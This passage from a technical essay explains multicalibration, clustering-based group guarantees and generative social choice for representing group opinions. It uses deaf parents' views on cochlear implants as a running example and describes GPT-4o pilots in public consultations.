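So far the question has had two possible answers, yes and no. With more options, a forecast is a list of shares, one for each option. If every share is a multiple of 10 percent, there are 11 possible forecasts for two options, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten. Full multicalibration checks the people given each forecast separately, so the number of respondents it needs grows exponentially with the number of options.

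Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, avoid most of this cost by not sorting people by forecast at all. Their test weights each person's error by a power of the prediction and averages the results over the group. Degree 1 uses no weights and is the same as multiaccuracy. For a yes-or-no question, degree 2 also requires that

average of x(y − x) over the group ≈ 0

where y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. In the last row of the table on implants, the predictions for deaf people are 16.7 points too low where the prediction is 33.3 and 16.7 points too high where it is 46.7. The plain errors cancel. The weighted ones don't:

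(0.333 × 0.167 − 0.467 × 0.167) / 2 ≈ −0.011

A test with a tolerance below 0.011 would therefore find the problem. For any fixed degree, the number of respondents grows only polynomially with the number of options.

Gopalan and colleagues also prove that degree 2 rules out overconfidence, meaning that within each group of the family, the forecasts can't vary more from person to person than the true probabilities do, up to the tolerance. The simulation in which 99.96 percent of Democrats voted for their own party's candidate would fail this test among voters as a whole. But a forecast that gives every member the group's average passes, so the test can miss differences that a simulator erases.

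### Letting the data define the groups

All these methods require someone to choose the family. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, instead assume that the population is a mixture of clusters, each with its own typical features, and that nobody knows who belongs to which. A person with features x belongs to cluster g with probability

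P(g | x) = w_g f(x | g) / Σ w_j f(x | j)

where w_g is the cluster's share of the population, f(x | g) measures how common those features are within it, and the sum runs over all the clusters. If someone has a 60 percent chance of belonging to one cluster and a 40 percent chance of belonging to another, and the forecast for them is off by 10 points, a tester can charge all 10 points to the likelier cluster or divide them 6 to 4. Dividing them protects small clusters better, because a small cluster may seldom be the likeliest one for anybody.

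A program can forecast well for a hidden group without working out who is in it. Dai and colleagues' method keeps every plausible way of dividing the population and makes forecasts that are calibrated for all of them at once. Its total error over T people grows as T^(1/2), even when the groups overlap. Finding the groups first and then forecasting for each works only if the groups are well separated, and Dai and colleagues show that the total error then grows as T^(2/3). For a million people, leaving out constant factors, the total error is 1,000 with their method and 10,000 when the groups are found first.

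Clustering removes the need to name a group, but the survey must still record something that distinguishes its members. The guarantee assumes that once a person's recorded features are known, their cluster makes no further difference to the answer. If the survey recorded only age, income and region, two mothers who match on all three would have to be equally likely to favor implants, even if only one is deaf. That assumption is false if the survey didn't record deafness or anything that reveals it, and the guarantee then doesn't hold. The proofs also require each cluster to make up at least a fixed share of the population, and they cover only yes-or-no outcomes.

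### From proved results to simulated opinions

The theorems cover forecasts of one outcome for people with recorded features, after a survey has collected real answers about that outcome. Applying them to any group and any question requires several inferences.

A forecast for a new question can't be corrected against answers, because there are none yet. A researcher could treat each person-question pair as one case, so that "deaf parents on questions about medical devices" becomes a group in the family. The guarantee would then hold on average over further questions drawn at random from the same source. But users don't choose questions at random, and the error on a question about implants can be large even when the average error is small.

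Training might also make a language model multicalibrated without any list of groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) proves that, for suitable network sizes, a neural network is multicalibrated for every group that a much smaller network could recognize if the larger network's loss (its average prediction error) is close to the lowest that any network of its size can reach. If it were not multicalibrated for one of these groups, combining it with the small network that recognizes the group would give a slightly larger network with a noticeably lower loss.

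This is the closest thing to a guarantee for groups that nobody listed, but its condition is hard to verify for a real model. Small groups also barely affect the loss. Correcting a 20-point error for all deaf people would lower the average squared error by 0.0038 × 0.20², or 0.00015, compared with an average squared error of about 0.25 on a question that divides people evenly.

For language models, the argument is still a conjecture. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses it to explain calibration in base models, and assumes that these models come close to a local minimum of the loss both on their training text and on each kind of test question. Even if this assumption holds, the model would be calibrated to what people wrote, and the people who write about deaf parents are not a random sample of deaf parents. Post-training also changes the model's predictions.

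None of these theorems covers simulated people who answer in their own words or whose answers to many questions must be consistent with one another. Researchers have begun to apply multicalibration to language models, but for a different purpose. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), the groups can be topics such as medicine, and the forecast is the probability that a model's answer is reliable.

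### Leaving no large group out

Justified representation protects groups without anyone having to list them or choose attributes, though it doesn't guarantee anything about how many people hold a view. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a common task in public consultations, condensing what n participants have written into k statements. Each statement stands for n/k people, so with 100 participants and five statements, each stands for 20. In the simplest version, people either approve of a statement or don't. If any 20 participants all approve of some statement, the final five must include a statement that at least one of those 20 approves of. The shared statement can be anything a person could write, and the 20 can be any of about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets of participants.

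Fish and colleagues use a stronger version, balanced justified representation, which assigns 20 participants to each statement and takes account of how highly they rate it. The five statements violate it if any group of 20 people all rate the same other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statements below that level. The equal assignment matters because a list can include everyone and still misrepresent how common each view is. If nine people in ten hold one view and the tenth holds the opposite, one statement for each view makes opinion look evenly divided.

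The process builds the list one statement at a time. In each round, it finds the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the remaining participants is as high as possible, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and removes them. No violation can occur under this process. Suppose 20 people all rated some statement at or above a certain level, but each was assigned a statement they rated below that level. When the first of them was removed, all 20 were still present, so the process could have picked the statement they shared. The statement it did pick must therefore have had a 20th-highest rating at or above that level. The person removed was among the 20 who rated that statement highest, so their rating was also at or above that level, which contradicts the assumption.

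The proof also shows that the guarantee is weak, since only one of the 20 has to do well. A group of 19 is guaranteed nothing. To cover 19 deaf parents in a panel of 10,000, the list would need at least 527 statements. A consultation with 100 deaf parents and five statements would protect any 20 of them who agree, including 20 who object to implants on cultural grounds.

### The model's two jobs

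The proof assumes that two tasks can be done perfectly: predicting how highly a given participant would rate a given statement, and producing the best possible statement for a set of participants. Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o for both tasks in a pilot on abortion policy, with 100 US residents who had written at length about their views and rated five example statements from 0 to 6.

The model's predictions of ratings that the researchers had withheld were off by 0.93 on average. When two ratings differed, the model correctly predicted which was higher 86.7 percent of the time. The figure was still 83.3 percent when both ratings were of the same statement, so the model did not rely only on knowing which statements are popular.

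Writing statements was harder. GPT-4o could write a statement for people who already agreed, but it struggled to find such people among the participants. So the researchers grouped participants with a separate clustering program, had the model write statements for each group, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings. In a test with random groups of four, each statement was scored by its lowest rating from any member, and a generated statement beat all four members' own statements 61 percent of the time. But the same model predicted those ratings, rather than the members providing them.

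A second sample of 100 residents then rated the final five statements. Each person was assigned one statement, with the assignment balanced across the five and chosen to make the ratings as high as possible. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The number was only slightly lower, at 78, for five statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single step from the same participants' texts. To look for violations, Fish and colleagues checked whether people would have preferred any statement on one list to their assigned statement on the other. At most 5 people objected to the process's list in this way and 9 to the single-step list, well short of the 20 needed for a violation. This is encouraging, but it tests each list against only five alternatives, while the guarantee covers every possible statement.

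*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) objects that the method simply assumes the model's statement is the best one. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a sequel with the same main title, work out what happens when it isn't. Suppose that predicted ratings can be wrong by up to β levels. Suppose also that a generated statement wins only a fraction γ of the support that the best statement would have, and that its supporters may rate it up to δ levels lower. With a more thorough version of the process, the guarantee weakens in two ways:

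- A group must be 1/γ times as large to have a claim.
- Its members may all end up as much as 2β + δ levels below the rating they would give the statement they share.

With β = 1, δ = 1 and γ = 0.8, a group in the pilot would need 25 members instead of 20. If all 25 would rate some missing statement "exceptionally" (6), the process would guarantee only that at least one of them has a statement they would rate "well" (3) or better. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no process can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β + δ when its requests have these errors. A β of 1 is optimistic for the pilot, because β must cover the largest error for any person and statement, and 0.93 was the average error.

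Boehmer and colleagues tested their process on three sets of drug reviews and one set of residents' suggestions for a city in Kentucky. Between 5 and 19 percent of the statements they sampled revealed a violation. When GPT-4o guessed the range of opinions without reading what the participants wrote, the figure was between 19 and 68 percent. GPT-4o, given a different prompt, supplied the ratings for this comparison in place of the participants, so it is only rough evidence that using what real people wrote reduces violations.

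Fish and colleagues propose a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Participants would vote on one another's statements as well as on the generated list, and the organizers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a violation.

### Simulated participants

That safeguard needs real participants, but an assistant that answers millions of questions can't consult them on each one. In *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study a system that would consult simulated people instead. For any contentious question, it would pick perhaps ten of them whose answers proportionally represent the population.

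A fairly small number of simulated people can represent a very large population. Kraiczy and colleagues say that about 9,000 randomly chosen individuals are enough for 8 billion people and ten answers, if a group needs an extra 3 percent of the population to claim an answer. But their formula gives about 16,000 for 3 percent, and 9,000 for 4 percent. With either margin, a group would need more than a tenth of humanity to be guaranteed one answer, so the guarantee doesn't cover deaf people, let alone deaf parents.

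The accuracy of the simulations is a more serious difficulty. Kraiczy and colleagues represent views and answers as directions in space, and measure how much a person likes an answer by the cosine of the angle between the two. Suppose every member of a large enough group is within an angle b of some answer. The system then guarantees at least one member an answer within

b + 2a + 4h

where a is the largest angle between a person's real view and the simulated answer, and h is the largest error in the quick predictions that decide which simulations to run. With b = 20°, a = 15° and h = 5°, the guaranteed angle is 70°, and the liking falls from 0.94 to 0.34.

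Researchers can measure *h* by running all the simulations. They can't observe *a* without knowing what the real people think about the question, which is what the simulation is supposed to supply. The experiments therefore treated the simulated answers as the truth and measured how well the chosen few represented the rest, so a list can score perfectly without representing any real person's view.

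### What each guarantee is good for

| | Multicalibration | Balanced justified representation |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | The forecast for a group is close to the group's real average | At least one member gets a statement as good as the one the group shares |
| Groups covered | Those in a chosen family, defined by recorded features | Any large enough set of participants who share a view |
| Smallest group | A size fixed in advance, which the survey must be large enough to support | Participants divided by statements |
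| Required data | Real answers to the question | Participants' opinions and accurate predictions of their ratings |
| Can someone choose the group after seeing the answers? | No | Yes |

The last row is possible because justified representation concerns opinions that the participants have already given. Multicalibration has to hold for people who haven't answered yet, and we can't tell from the answers collected so far which differences are due to chance and which are real.

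A user who wants to know what share of deaf parents favor implants needs an accurate forecast, and five statements that each stand for 20 percent are a crude substitute. A researcher writing a questionnaire may care more about which objections exist. A fair list of statements would show that some opponents regard deafness as a culture, if enough participants shared that view, while even a perfectly calibrated forecast of 30 percent would not. Unlike support coverage, a fair list doesn't require anyone to choose axes in advance.

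Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such summaries can help a public understand itself but should not be used to make binding decisions. One reason they give is that every method of this kind builds in assumptions about who and what counts as representative. Opinion polls, for example, assume that a small sample mirrors the whole population.

Both guarantees make that assumption. Suppose a pollster surveys deaf parents by telephone and mostly reaches those who can hear well enough with an implant to take the call. Multicalibration would move the forecast for deaf parents toward these respondents' answers, and justified representation would divide the statements among the same respondents. Both guarantees would cover the parents who answered, but not those who couldn't hear the phone.
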